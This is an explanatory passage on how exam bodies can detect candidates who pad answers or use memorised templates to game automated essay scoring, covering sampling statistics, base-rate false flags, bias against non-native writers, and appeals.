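With the figures from the last example, the gap between the software's mark and the examiner's has an SD of about 8 marks. If a quarter of candidates start padding their answers and gain 6 marks each, the average gap rises by 1.5 marks. A random sample of about 450 scripts per sitting has an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If only 5% of candidates pad, the rise is 0.3 marks, and the exam body would need about 11,300 scripts per sitting for the same chance. Random re-marking is therefore an affordable way to detect padding only when many candidates do it.

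### Templates shared by a school or coaching centre

Software can compare all the scripts in a sitting, which no human marker can do. Pearson builds its list of templates by comparing large numbers of PTE answers and extracting the passages that recur. Researchers then remove ordinary phrases such as "in conclusion" and trace each template to a website or forum that recommends it. In the PTE's speaking tasks, Hughes and Clesham also found the same text in answers to different questions, which suggested that candidates had memorised general templates rather than answers to leaked questions.

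An exam body could do the same within each school or coaching centre, but similar wording has innocent explanations. Pupils may have studied the same textbook or learned the same quotations, and all of them can take phrases from the question.

Software that compares every script with every other can also flag chance matches. An exam with 100,000 scripts has about 5 billion possible pairs. If two honest scripts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a suspicious passage, about 5,000 pairs will do so. A school with 200 candidates has only 19,900 pairs, so even one chance match there would be unlikely. A passage shared by 30 candidates at one school and nobody elsewhere is strong evidence of a common source, though it does not show that the source was improper.

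Templates also change once candidates learn that a detector exists. Samant and colleagues report that the share of PTE answers flagged rose with each new version of their detector, then fell until the next release. They suspected that candidates had switched templates, and found support for this in recent answers and in social media posts saying that the "algorithm had changed". A fall in flagged answers can therefore mean that the detector is out of date. To check, the exam body needs the random human sample and a regular search for new templates.

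Some of the advice has improved, though. Samant and colleagues found that online videos increasingly warn candidates that a template alone will not earn a high score, and tell them to address the question and write correct English.

### When gaming is rare, most flags are wrong

A flag that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the candidates it picks out. If 1% of 100,000 scripts are gamed, a flag that catches 80% of those and wrongly picks out 5% of the rest will flag 800 gamed scripts and 4,950 that were not gamed.

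| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not gamed | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flags, or about 14%, are correct, because 5% of the honest scripts is far more than the number of gamed ones. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of honest scripts, 62% of its flags would be correct. If it still wrongly flagged 5% but 10% of scripts were gamed instead of 1%, 64% of its flags would be correct.

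A detector's test results may not carry over to an exam where gaming is rarer. When Samant and colleagues tested their PTE detector, every flag was right, but more than half of the test answers relied heavily on templates. Suppose the detector caught 58% of gamed scripts in an exam where 1% were gamed. If it wrongly flagged one honest script in a thousand, about 85% of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 7% of honest scripts, the highest rate compatible with the test, about 8% of its flags would be right.

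A flag should therefore send a script to a human marker, not trigger a penalty. Giving zero to every flagged script in the example would punish 4,950 honest candidates to catch 800. Marking all 5,750 by hand at ten minutes each would take about 960 hours, compared with nearly 16,700 hours for the whole exam. Honest candidates lose nothing if people and software mark to the same standard. But if the software is 3 marks more generous, a wrongly flagged candidate loses 3 marks, so the exam body has to align the two standards first.

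Pearson's automatic zero for PTE essays is harder to defend on this reasoning. However, Pearson set the threshold high to avoid wrong flags, and much more than 1% of PTE answers may be gamed. In 2024, Pearson announced that people would also mark the content of every answer to two of the speaking tasks, and that a senior marker would settle disagreements. Hughes and Clesham describe no such change for the essay.

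Human marking of flagged scripts misses the 200 gamed scripts that weren't flagged. Only about 1 in 470 unflagged scripts is gamed, so a random check of 2,000 of them would find about four on average, if the markers recognised them.

### Non-native writers and coached candidates

Wrong flags may affect some candidates more than others. Of the 90 real essays the BABEL flag picked, 88 came from tests of English proficiency, although those tests supplied only 65% of the essays. The one example that Cahill and colleagues print has many misspellings and some long words that do not quite fit. The software treats misused rare words as a sign of nonsense, but a learner can write them in good faith. Human markers had given these essays low marks, which limits the harm in this case.

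An average can hide such a difference. If a fifth of honest candidates are writing in a second language, and the software flags 13% of them and 3% of the others, the overall rate of wrong flags is still 5%. The exam body should therefore measure the rate for each group separately, using blind human marks. Hughes and Clesham say that the system must not disadvantage particular candidates, but they give no figures by first language.

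Teachers also give learners useful phrases to memorise, and an essay without the usual linking phrases would be harder to follow. People at Pearson treat an answer as gamed only if a large part of it is memorised and the rest does not adequately address the question or show a good-faith attempt to answer it. An answer that opens with a memorised introduction and then argues the case in the candidate's own words would not count as gamed. A flag that only counted matching words might not distinguish that answer from a gamed one.

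Some coached candidates do not know they are doing anything wrong. Hughes and Clesham describe PTE candidates who repeat phrases to fill the time in speaking tasks, or speak like a robot, because someone told them the software gives higher marks for it. Such advice may not raise their scores. When a template turns up across a whole school or coaching centre, the exam body can do more good by telling the centre and its candidates that the template earns no marks than by treating each candidate as a separate suspect.

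### Does writing for the grader break any rule?

Honest candidates also write long answers, choose formal words and add headings. An exam body cannot reasonably call these things misconduct because its software overvalues them, and it would be hard to prove what a candidate intended. Hughes and Clesham avoid the words "cheating" and "malpractice" because intent varies so much between candidates. The exam body can still refuse to give marks for padding, just as an examiner gives none for irrelevant material. Copying a long passage from someone else's essay, however, may break a rule against plagiarism, whatever its effect on the software.

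### Appeals

UK policy on AI regulation includes a principle of contestability and redress, as Williamson notes, so a candidate should be able to challenge a decision that began with a flag. Template matches are the easiest to contest, because the exam body can show the candidate the matching passages. A candidate would find it much harder to answer a statement that an essay is unusually far from the training essays, or that its mark is 7 points higher than expected.

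University students in England and Wales can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA cannot reconsider academic judgement, meaning decisions that require an expert's opinion, but it can examine the facts and whether the process was fair. Wonkhe argues that who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. On that view, a student could challenge a zero that software gave to a flagged essay.

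In a case before the OIA, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's explanation of how they had done the marking than to a detection tool. The case was not about gaming, but an exam body that relied only on a detection tool's flag would have no such explanation to offer.

When a script is flagged for a suspected template, a human marker who knows about the flag may look for reasons to mark it down, but one who doesn't may mistake the template for the candidate's own work. Pearson gives human markers of the PTE speaking tasks a label for the strength of the evidence, such as "Some evidence of gaming". An exam body could instead have one examiner mark the script without seeing the flag or the software's mark. A second examiner would then check the matching passages and decide whether they justified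 changing that mark. If both decisions were recorded, an appeal panel could see how the first examiner judged the answer without knowing it had been flagged.
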